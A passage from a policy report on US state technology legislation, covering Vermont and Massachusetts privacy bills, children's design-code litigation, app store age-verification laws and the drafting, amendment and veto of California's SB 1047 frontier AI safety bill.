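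| Text | What a company may collect | Sale of sensitive data | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULC act, 2021 | What people expect or benefit from; for other uses, notice and a chance to refuse | With express consent | Each state decides |
| EPIC and Consumer Reports bill, 2024 | What the requested service needs | Banned | Yes, except small businesses |
| Maryland law, 2024 | What the requested service needs | Banned | No |
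| Vermont H.121, 2024 (vetoed) | What the requested service needs | Banned | Yes, in limited cases |
| Vermont S.71, 2026 | What its disclosed purposes need | With consent | No |

The consumer groups judge the final law too harshly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* ranks it among the broadest in the country. It will let Vermonters learn which companies bought their data and, where feasible, question some automated decisions about them. In VermontBiz's *Legislature passes data privacy bill, S.71*, Representative Mike Marcotte defended it as a "New England framework" that took account of residents and businesses. The law does not take effect until January 2028. Legislators also said they would consider adding a right to sue if the attorney general lacked the resources to enforce the law.

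### The unfinished bill in Massachusetts

Massachusetts could still adopt more of the groups' approach. The state Senate's bill would use Maryland's limits on collection and ban the sale of sensitive data. The House bill would ban only the sale of precise location data, but it would let people sue companies that hold large amounts of data. In their July letter, EPIC and Consumer Reports asked the committee reconciling the bills to combine the Senate's limits with the House's right to sue, which would bring the law close to their own 2024 bill.

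They argued that a single case against a large technology company could occupy the attorney general's privacy staff for years. They cited Illinois as an example of what private suits can do. A 2008 law there lets people sue over misuse of their fingerprints or face scans, and a lawsuit under it led Clearview AI to stop selling its facial recognition system to private companies. In an October opinion article for the news site CommonWealth Beacon, Suresh (2026) was still urging Massachusetts legislators to let people sue under the final law.

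## Children's design codes and app store age checks

The privacy bill that Vermont's governor vetoed in 2024 also contained rules for children's online services. Similar rules were already law in California, whose legislators had adapted them from a British regulator's code. NetChoice, a technology trade association, has persuaded courts to block much of the California law. Since 2025 several states have enacted a different kind of child-safety law, which requires app stores to check users' ages. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supports these laws, while Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, oppose them.

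### From a British code to a California bill

Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, founded the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online. In 2017 she proposed amending a data protection bill to make Britain's privacy regulator write design standards for services children use, and the government accepted the amendment. The regulator published the Age Appropriate Design Code in 2020 and gave companies until September 2021 to comply. Shortly before that deadline, Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default and YouTube announced that it would turn off autoplay for under-18s. 5Rights could therefore point to these changes when it took the idea to California.

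5Rights sponsored AB 2273, which Assembly members Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, and Jordan Cunningham, a Republican, introduced in February 2022. The bill's findings referred companies to the British code for guidance. In August, legislators exempted broadband providers and physical products and gave companies 90 days to correct a violation, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The legislature passed the bill unanimously, and the governor signed it in September.

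Sheppard Mullin's *California* describes the act as mirroring the British code, and most of the duties did carry over.

| British standard | California's version | Status in California |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to children | Also covers exposure to harmful content | Blocked in 2024 on free speech grounds |
| Establish users' ages, or protect everyone as a child | Nearly the same | In effect since April 2026 |
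| High privacy by default | Nearly the same | In effect since April 2026 |
| Location tracking off by default | Allowed only when strictly necessary | In effect since April 2026 |
| No detrimental use of children's data | No "materially detrimental" use | Blocked as too vague |
| Profiling off by default | Nearly the same | Blocked as too vague |
| No design tricks that weaken privacy | Also covers tricks that harm well-being | Blocked as too vague |
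| Standards for connected toys | Omitted | None |

The British code explains how to comply with data protection law, and a company that departs from it can try to show that it complied in another way. California's main change was to turn the standards into direct legal duties, with penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. It left enforcement to the attorney general. In California, the rules also had to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech more strongly than British law does.

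### NetChoice's lawsuit

NetChoice sued in December 2022, before the act took effect. A federal judge in San Jose, Beth Labson Freeman, blocked the whole act in September 2023.

In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept only part of that order in place. It agreed that the state could not make companies assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material and then plan to reduce the risk, because this would compel companies to give opinions about content and press them to restrict it. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the ruling and noted that ordinary privacy rules often raise no such problem. The court also blocked the 90-day correction period because its wording depended on the assessments, so the lawsuit removed one of the concessions legislators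 had made to companies in August 2022.

The appeals court sent the rest back because Freeman had not applied the Supreme Court's new test for a *facial challenge*, which is a challenge to a law as a whole rather than to its application to one company. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the challenger has to examine everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones.

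NetChoice then challenged the act's definition of covered companies, which includes those whose services children are "likely" to use. In March 2025, in the Northern District of California case *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Freeman agreed that this definition depended on content and blocked the whole act again. The Ninth Circuit disagreed a year later. A company can be covered just because its audience data shows many children, and the state suggested that this could happen to a ride-hailing or ticketing app. NetChoice had not shown how the act would affect such businesses.

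The March 2026 ruling kept five provisions blocked because they were too vague for companies to know what they prohibited. Vagueness is a separate constitutional objection from free speech, though courts apply it more strictly when a law affects speech. The state offered clear examples of harm, such as using a child's data to recommend tobacco, but the judges thought sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings were the difficult cases. They also rejected the phrase "best interests of children". A family court applies a similar phrase to one child after hearing the facts, but a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its product.

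The British regulator took the phrase "best interests" of the child from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, and published guidance on applying it. California's legislators copied the phrase without defining it, so companies there had less help interpreting it than British companies did.

NetChoice emphasises that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked, while EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) treats the ruling as a defeat for the industry. Both have a point, because NetChoice kept most of the provisions blocked but lost its argument against the act as a whole.

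The ruling took effect on 3 April 2026, along with the duties the court had unblocked. Lawyers disagree about whether companies must now enforce their own published policies. Pozza, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*, list this duty among those now in effect. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, considers it still blocked, because the state did not appeal that part of Freeman's order. By June the case was back in the district court, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy 2026* (2026). NetChoice can still argue there that the legislature would not have passed the act without the 90-day correction period. If the court agrees, the rest of the act would fall too.

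### How other states rewrote the code

Four more states have enacted design codes: Maryland in 2024, Nebraska and Vermont in 2025, and South Carolina in 2026. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Challenge to Maryland’s “Kid Code” Survives Motion to Dismiss* that advocates promoted the California text to other states despite its obvious constitutional problems.

Maryland's law supports part of his argument. Legislators passed it after Freeman's first order but before the 2024 appeal ruling, and they kept both the impact assessments and the phrase "best interests of children". The state's attorney general had warned of some legal risk before the bill passed, according to The Daily Record's *Big Tech lawsuit over MD ‘Kids Code’ can move forward, judge rules* (2025). But Maryland dropped California's duty to estimate ages and defined "best interests" by listing harms that companies must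 avoid, such as foreseeable physical or financial harm. Marmor warns that the phrase now exposes Maryland's law to the same challenge. The definition gives Maryland a defense that California did not have, and the Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in Maryland.

NetChoice sued Maryland over its Kids Code in February 2025. In November a federal judge let the case proceed but left the law in effect, as Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland ‘Kids Code’* (2025) reported. In July 2026 he allowed NetChoice to amend its complaint again, according to Mealey's *Judge Allows Amended Complaint Filing In NetChoice Challenge To Maryland Minors’ Law* (2026).

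Vermont's drafters had more time to respond to the California case. In his 2024 veto message, Governor Phil Scott noted that a court had already blocked California's law and recommended waiting for the appeal before writing a new bill. The version he signed in June 2025 does not require impact assessments. It restricts designs that foreseeably cause compulsive use or emotional distress, though the content a child saw cannot by itself prove such harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Loeb & Loeb warns that it may cover a company even if only 2 per cent of its audience is under 18.

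Nebraska narrowed the model differently. Its law defines a child as someone under 13 and relies on what a company actually knows about a user's age, so companies have less need to guess. Both choices follow the federal children's privacy law, as Keller and Heckman's *Kids and Teens Privacy 2025 Look Back and 2026 Predictions* (2026) explains. Nebraska's law took effect in January 2026. NetChoice had objected to the bill in the legislature, but as of early 2026 nobody had challenged Nebraska's law or Vermont's in court.

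EPIC notes that South Carolina's law, like Vermont's and Nebraska's, avoids the terms the Ninth Circuit found vague. NetChoice still sued on 9 February 2026, four days after the governor signed the law and it took effect. NetChoice argues that the law interferes with how services "select, rank, recommend, and display speech", according to Baird Holm's *NetChoice Continues Challenges Against State Social Media Design Laws*. No court had blocked the law by June.

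The template carried some of California's constitutional problems into Maryland, but later drafters removed the clauses that courts had ruled against. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026), an adviser to the children's group Common Sense Media, treats the latest ruling as guidance for more redrafting. A shared template makes redrafting easier because drafters can use a ruling on one state's clause to revise similar clauses elsewhere. It also helps NetChoice, which can reuse its arguments.

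### Moving age checks to app stores

A different group of campaigners wrote the App Store Accountability Act. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, says in *Internet Safety Month Victories* that it helped the child-safety campaigner Melissa McKay and the lawyer Joel Thayer write the act. Thayer (2025), who discloses that his Digital Progress Institute helped design it, cites the California case as an example of how hard it is to make individual websites check ages. A phone's app store already has an account for each user and a way to contact parents, so it could check once for every app.

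Under the Texas version, an app store must verify each user's age by a "commercially reasonable" method and link a minor's account to a parent's. The parent has to approve every app the minor downloads and every purchase within an app. The store passes the user's age group to the app's developer, who must give the app an age rating. Adults have to prove their age too, because the store cannot otherwise tell who is a minor.

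More than 50 groups launched the Digital Childhood Alliance in February 2025 to promote the App Store Accountability Act nationwide, according to PR Newswire's *Over 50 Child Advocacy Groups Unite to Demand App Store Accountability* (2025). In March, Utah became the first state to enact it. Texas followed in May, and Louisiana passed its own version in June. Daily Citizen's *Proposed ‘App Store Accountability’ Act Would Force Apps and App Stores* traces the federal bill of the same name to the alliance's model legislation.

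Litigation over the Texas law has advanced furthest. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Apple and Google, sued in October 2025, and a student group sued separately. On 23 December, nine days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it. In the order, the Western District of Texas (2025) applied strict scrutiny and compared the law to one that made bookshops check every customer's age at the door.

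The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended Pitman's order while it considered the state's appeal. It took a much narrower view of the speech involved, reasoning that an app store's listings mostly propose transactions and that even a free app usually takes the user's data in return. The law therefore had to be only a reasonable fit for its purpose, as 600 Camp's *Apps, Speech, and Commerce* (2026) explains. ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to intervene in July, so Texas can enforce the law for now. A Fifth Circuit panel has since heard the appeal itself, as Sellers's *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (2026) reported in August.

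That appeal matters more for Louisiana's law, due to take effect in July 2026, than for Utah's. Louisiana is in the same circuit, so the panel's reasoning will largely decide whether its law survives too. Utah is in another circuit, whose judges could disagree. As signed, the Utah law required age checks from May 2026 and let parents sue from the end of that year. For the right to sue, the Texas legislature relied instead on its existing consumer protection law.

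### Meta's support and its rivals' objections

Meta had been publicly calling for app stores to handle parental approval since November 2023, well before the alliance existed. In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported, citing people familiar with the funding, that Meta was helping to pay for the alliance. The alliance's director had told a Louisiana Senate committee that the group received money from technology companies, but had declined to name them. Nonprofit groups generally do not have to name their donors. A contributor to Deseret News (2025), a Utah newspaper, wrote that they had nearly supported the federal bill before learning of Meta's role.

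The funding matters because legislators relied on the alliance's material. A summary of the federal bill from Senator Mike Lee's office cites an alliance poll in which 88 per cent of parents wanted app stores to require their approval for a new app. The summary also presents the support of more than 100 child advocacy groups as evidence of demand. Meta's funding is not evidence that it wrote the text or that the groups' concern was insincere. The groups had their own reasons to back the bill, and NCOSE had criticised Meta for years.

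Meta still has a clear commercial interest in the app store acts. It runs no major phone app store, so Apple and Google would do most of the checking and collect the most sensitive documents. If a child got onto Instagram with a false age, Meta could blame the store. Meta also belongs to NetChoice, which has spent years fighting the design codes that would require changes to Instagram itself. But the app store acts do not free Meta from all responsibility. Once a store tells Meta that a user is twelve, Meta can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and other laws on children's data may then apply.

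ACT | The App Association, which opposes the bill, concedes that it would add to Meta's burdens. *Into the Metaverse* (2025), the association's paper, argues that Meta accepts them because the bill would get the company "off the hook" for harm on its own services. The association represents small app developers, but Bloomberg News reported in 2022 that it got more than half its money from Apple. Legislators therefore heard from advocacy groups backed by large technology companies on both sides of the bill.

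Apple and Google object to app store age checks mainly on privacy grounds. An adult who wants a weather app would have to prove their age, and Google has complained that stores would share children's ages with developers who don't need them. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the Texas governor in 2025 to ask for changes or a veto. Both companies would rather let parents enter a child's age and share an age range with the apps that need it. This approach would also spare the companies the cost and legal risk of verifying ages.

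The same dispute has reached Congress. A House committee approved the App Store Accountability Act on 5 March 2026, according to ACT | The App Association (2026). The association was running a six-figure advertising campaign for a rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act. California has already passed a compromise, a 2025 law written by Wicks, who carried the design code in 2022. A parent enters a child's age when setting up a device, and the device sends apps the child's age group. No one has to show identification. Google and Meta supported the law, which takes effect in January 2027.

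## California's SB 1047 and the groups that sponsored it

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. The groups announced their role the day he introduced it, whereas Meta's funding of the Digital Childhood Alliance emerged through news reports. Critics still accused the sponsors of being a small circle of AI safety advocates writing rules for a whole industry. Legislators amended the bill ten times in just over six months, partly to satisfy Anthropic, one of the companies it would have regulated.

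### From an intent bill to a full text

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at one of SB 1047's sponsors, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Senator Scott Wiener became interested in AI risk by talking to people in San Francisco who worried about it. In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an *intent bill*, which states what the legislature means to do and cannot advance until its author adds full legal text. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Wiener explained that he wanted something in print so that people could comment on it before the 2024 session.

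SB 294 contained the outline of the later bill. It would have required developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to test for dangerous abilities, tell the state how they would respond to warning signs, and accept liability for foreseeable harm. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model. Before publishing SB 294, Wiener consulted outside experts, including the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the plan.

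Wiener then looked for organisations to help turn the outline into a bill, Calvin said, and three became sponsors:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin's employer, is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. It probably supplied most of the technical knowledge.
- Encode Justice, a youth group founded by Sneha Revanur, brought young campaigners and allies from outside the AI field. It recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the cause, according to a passage by the policy analyst Dean Ball that the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes.
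- Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted the public to share in the benefits of AI. Its main interest was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and small companies that could not afford to train large models.

Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits Economic Security with the idea of CalCompute. That is doubtful because CalCompute was already in SB 294, and Wiener's announcement said it built on a Stanford University proposal for a national research cloud. Economic Security could have suggested it only by advising Wiener before he published SB 294. The group did make CalCompute its priority. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Wiener's February 2024 announcement of SB 1047, the statement from the group's director, Teri Olle, was mostly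 about public computing, while Calvin's was mostly about safety practices.

It is harder to establish who wrote the rest. Some accounts credit the first draft to Dan Hendrycks, the computer scientist who directs CAIS. Ball argues in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that Hendrycks and CAIS drafted the bill "in all but name". Gorrell (2024), writing for the same news site, Pirate Wires, had used that phrase about the Action Fund in July. Gorrell relied largely on Calvin's description of the group's help. Calvin had said that the group gave "technical advising" and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went into the bill.

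Calvin's answer doesn't rule out that Hendrycks or his colleagues wrote the first full text, since a senator can decide what a bill should do and leave most of the wording to someone else. If Calvin's account is right, the intent bill is good evidence that Wiener had settled the main policies before the sponsors joined him. But Wiener later said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted SB 1047. California's Legislative Counsel keeps its drafting files confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much of the sponsors' wording survived.

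### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to *covered models*, defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. The operations threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to 80,000 Hours, no existing model met both thresholds in August 2024.

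A company that modified someone else's covered model took on the developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on computing for the modification. A state agency could change the number of operations starting in 2027, but could adjust the dollar amounts only for inflation. Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that the legislature would have had to pass another law to reach smaller developers.

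The bill was about *critical harm*, which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

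It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests and keep the results. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

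The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that let people download its model did not have to be able to shut down the downloaded copies.

From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. The bill would also have barred them from punishing employees or contractors who warned the attorney general or the labour commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk, and required them to offer an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

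The largest penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

The central duty was to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American negligence law. Calvin gave the example of a future Meta model that anyone could download. In his example, Meta's tests showed that the model could easily attack critical infrastructure, so the company trained it to refuse such requests. Someone then removed the refusals for a small sum and caused a disaster. Meta would not automatically have been liable. A court would have considered how good Meta's safety protocol was, whether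 the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how carefully Meta had investigated the risk.

Opponents compared holding developers liable to suing an engine maker because a driver hit someone. Calvin replied that engine makers can be liable when they could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Anthropic made the related argument that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can train an AI system to refuse. That is a good reason to treat the two products differently, but it is less reassuring for companies that publish their models, because they cannot stop people who download a model from removing its refusals. Ball predicted that this liability would slowly end the free release of the most capable models. Calvin accepted that the objection was reasonable but thought a company should not be able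 to disclaim all responsibility for a danger it could foresee.

### How the text changed

The Senate and Assembly committees' analyses show the main changes to the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in March, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes it as it stood in June.

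| Clause | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million minimum for modified models |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | The same division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board and an existing agency |
| Standard of safety | Rule out hazardous abilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
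| False certification | Perjury | Perjury | No perjury clause |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |
| Civil penalties without harm | Allowed | Allowed | Only for an imminent threat |
| Published, uniform prices for AI and computing | Required | Required | Dropped |

The March version required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out the finished model having a hazardous ability, even after other people modified it. A developer that made this determination certified it to the state under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. Any other developer had to adopt the safeguards. Few developers could predict a model's abilities that confidently before training it.

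The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, before the largest changes. Wiener then added the $100 million test, partly because founders of small AI companies feared that falling computing costs would eventually bring them above a limit based only on operations. In June the Assembly's privacy committee, under Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, removed the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe. It also made outside audits compulsory and put the Frontier Model Division under a board. The bill now covered fewer companies, but none of them could avoid the main duties by predicting that its model would be harmless.

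Wiener announced the most important concessions on 15 August, when the bill was in the Assembly's appropriations committee. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the provision on uniform prices, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". They also transferred the job of updating the computing threshold, issuing guidance and regulating auditors to the existing Government Operations Agency.

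Startups had objected to the pricing rules, and advocates of openly available models had asked for more certainty about modified models. Opponents had also claimed that the bill's perjury clause would send startup founders to prison. Calvin called these claims wild, since perjury requires a deliberate lie and the bill did not cover startups that spent less than $100 million on a model. The clause did little for safety and was easy for opponents to attack, so the sponsors lost little when Wiener removed it.

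The CalCompute proposal also shrank. Early versions of the bill required the state's technology department to hire consultants and create the cluster. Under the final text, a consortium would first have written a plan for the cluster, but only if the legislature provided the money.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) sent its requested changes on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the appropriations committee and had earlier carried California's children's design code. The company said it would support the bill if legislators made all of the changes and might support it if they made only some.

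Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent AI catastrophes. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. State officials with less experience might therefore require the wrong precautions. Anthropic wanted each company to write and publish its own safety plan, and it wanted the state to punish companies that had no plan or lied about it. Under this proposal, a poor plan would count against a company in court if a catastrophe followed.

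This argument is strong against detailed technical rules. It works less well when a company ignores an obvious danger, because damages paid after mass casualties come too late and may exceed what the company can pay. Legislators compromised by limiting civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat while still letting courts step in earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of an order to fix a serious vulnerability before the developer continues selling the model.

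| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another agency kept some of its powers |
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Accepted for most civil penalties, but not for court orders |
| Make the quality of a safety plan relevant to reasonable care | Accepted |
| Remove the perjury clause | Accepted |
| Remove the pricing rules | Accepted |
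| Set a higher threshold for modified models | Accepted in part: $10 million, without a percentage test |
| Stop requiring cloud companies to check large customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly refused, though contractors got lighter duties |
| Delete "other grave harms" from the definition of critical harm | Refused |

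Several of the August amendments closely match Anthropic's letter, and Wiener publicly acknowledged its influence. He said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). He also told KQED that he would not agree to amendments that made the bill weak. Calvin said the state's budget deficit also contributed to the changes by making legislators reluctant to pay for a new regulator.

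On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed. The company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried that the agency's rules for auditors could be used to dictate safety methods, and that the attorney general could seek court orders too freely. Astral Codex Ten describes the letter as support, and it was useful to the bill's supporters, but Anthropic never plainly asked the governor to sign.

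Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that some safety advocates thought Wiener had given away too much. Their complaint is fair about enforcement, but in return the August version required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports. Under earlier drafts, developers would have sent these only to the state.

### The case against the sponsors

The critics' first charge was about CAIS's funding. Gorrell and Ball both reported that CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. That movement tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. CAIS set up the Action Fund partly because legislators, including Wiener, were asking for help and American charities can do only limited lobbying.

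The grants help explain why CAIS had experts available when Wiener needed them, but they don't show that the foundation chose any of the bill's clauses. Ball also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, one of which sponsored a Wiener housing bill. This is weak evidence of influence over AI policy, because Wiener was already well known for supporting more housing, and a senator can work with a foundation's grantees on housing without sharing its views on AI.

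The second, more serious charge concerned Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded that sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems. It launched publicly in mid-July 2024, two weeks after he testified for the bill before the Assembly's judiciary committee. Gorrell argued that SB 1047 would create customers for the company and let Hendrycks influence the state's standards for judging models.

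Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would check whether companies had done what they said, much as an accountant does, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Gorrell answered that auditors and developers would still need test results, which Gray Swan's software could help to produce. Gorrell's argument was stronger, because a person can benefit from a law without selling the exact service it requires.

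Hendrycks then announced that he would divest from Gray Swan to remove the conflict. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of the shares he gave up at about $20 million. If that figure is roughly right, profit was probably not his main motive. The history of the audit clause also weakens the charge. The March version mentioned audits only "as appropriate", and a legislative committee made outside audits compulsory in June. The sponsors could have suggested that change, but there is no evidence that they did. Still, Hendrycks had been promoting the bill for months before the public could learn of his stake, and legislators should have known about it before he testified.

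More broadly, Ball complained that Wiener had listened to too few people. He contrasted this with the U.S. Senate, which had heard from more than 150 people at its forums on AI, including technology executives, academics, investors and trade unionists. He thought AI safety groups had shaped SB 1047 because they were the first to offer legislators detailed advice.

Wiener's supporters could answer that anyone had been able to comment on the intent bill since September 2023 and that six policy and fiscal committees had since considered the full bill. The bill also had endorsers well beyond effective altruism, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, the service workers' union SEIU, the Latino Community Foundation, the software company Notion, and Elon Musk. But endorsing a finished bill is different from helping to write it. Several provisions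 that had little to do with catastrophes and had angered potential allies stayed in the bill until August. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's proponents had "underrated this issue until very late in the process". A wider group of drafters might have caught those problems in the winter.

### The interests of the opponents

The bill's opponents had at least as much at stake as its sponsors. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which would probably have had to comply with the bill, all opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle risks to national security, a reasonable position that would also have spared the company a state law while Congress had not acted. Trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, also lobbied against the bill.

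The most vocal opponent was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies. The bill did not directly cover startups that built on freely available models, but they had good reason to worry that Meta and others might stop releasing such models. The firm also stood to gain, however, if the companies it had funded could keep using these models for free.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and an especially influential critic of the bill, wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, cited her when opposing the bill. According to an article quoted by Astral Codex Ten, neither Li's essay nor the politicians' statements mentioned her AI startup, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Hendrycks had made a similar omission. Li's omission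 does not make her argument wrong, but the bill addressed much of it by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

Some accusations against the bill's opponents were as poorly supported as the ones about housing grants. Astral Codex Ten speculates about Pelosi's investments and family politics without showing that either affected her position. Other Democrats in Congress had objections that did not depend on any financial interest. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" with it. Representative Zoe Lofgren thought that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support the bill's requirements, and that the bill overlooked present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

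She was also among eight members of Congress who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so incorporating elsewhere would not have avoided it. Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of what it costs to train a model. A sponsor had good reason to estimate low, but even several times that amount would hardly justify giving up the California market.

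The companies that favored the bill also had interests at stake. Anthropic kept control of its models and already had a safety policy much like the one the bill required, so it had less to change than Meta. Musk's company xAI competed with OpenAI. Even so, Anthropic and xAI were supporting a law that they too would have had to obey.

### The votes and the veto

Opposition grew even as Wiener made concessions. Only one senator voted against the bill on the floor in May. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the details than about stopping the first law of its kind before other states copied it, in which case no amendments would have satisfied them.

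Public opinion on SB 1047 was harder to measure. One poll by opponents used loaded wording. According to Astral Codex Ten, people on both sides then agreed on a fairer description, and Californians supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25. Few respondents probably knew much about the bill beyond that description.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted him as writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he argued that SB 1047, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the simplest uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

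In his first objection, Newsom identified a real gap. Calvin had already conceded that some dangerous models would fall below the threshold. He argued that if someone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, it would spread whatever California's liability law said, so the state should concentrate on projects large enough for a law to affect. Newsom's second objection applies better to a hiring or lending tool than to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a model is dangerous because of what it can do, and a person misusing it is unlikely to obey a rule about high-risk settings.

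Astral Codex Ten dismissed Newsom's stated reasons for the veto and blamed wealthy investors, above all Ron Conway. Conway, an ally of Newsom, had given $200,000 to help the governor survive a recall election in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. His access to Newsom may well have mattered, but Newsom had also heard from members of Congress, researchers and large employers, and the donation alone is not enough to establish who persuaded him.

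In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while legislators could still change the text. Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise him on AI rules. Wiener said he would work with them, and in 2025 he introduced a narrower bill, SB 53.

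## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

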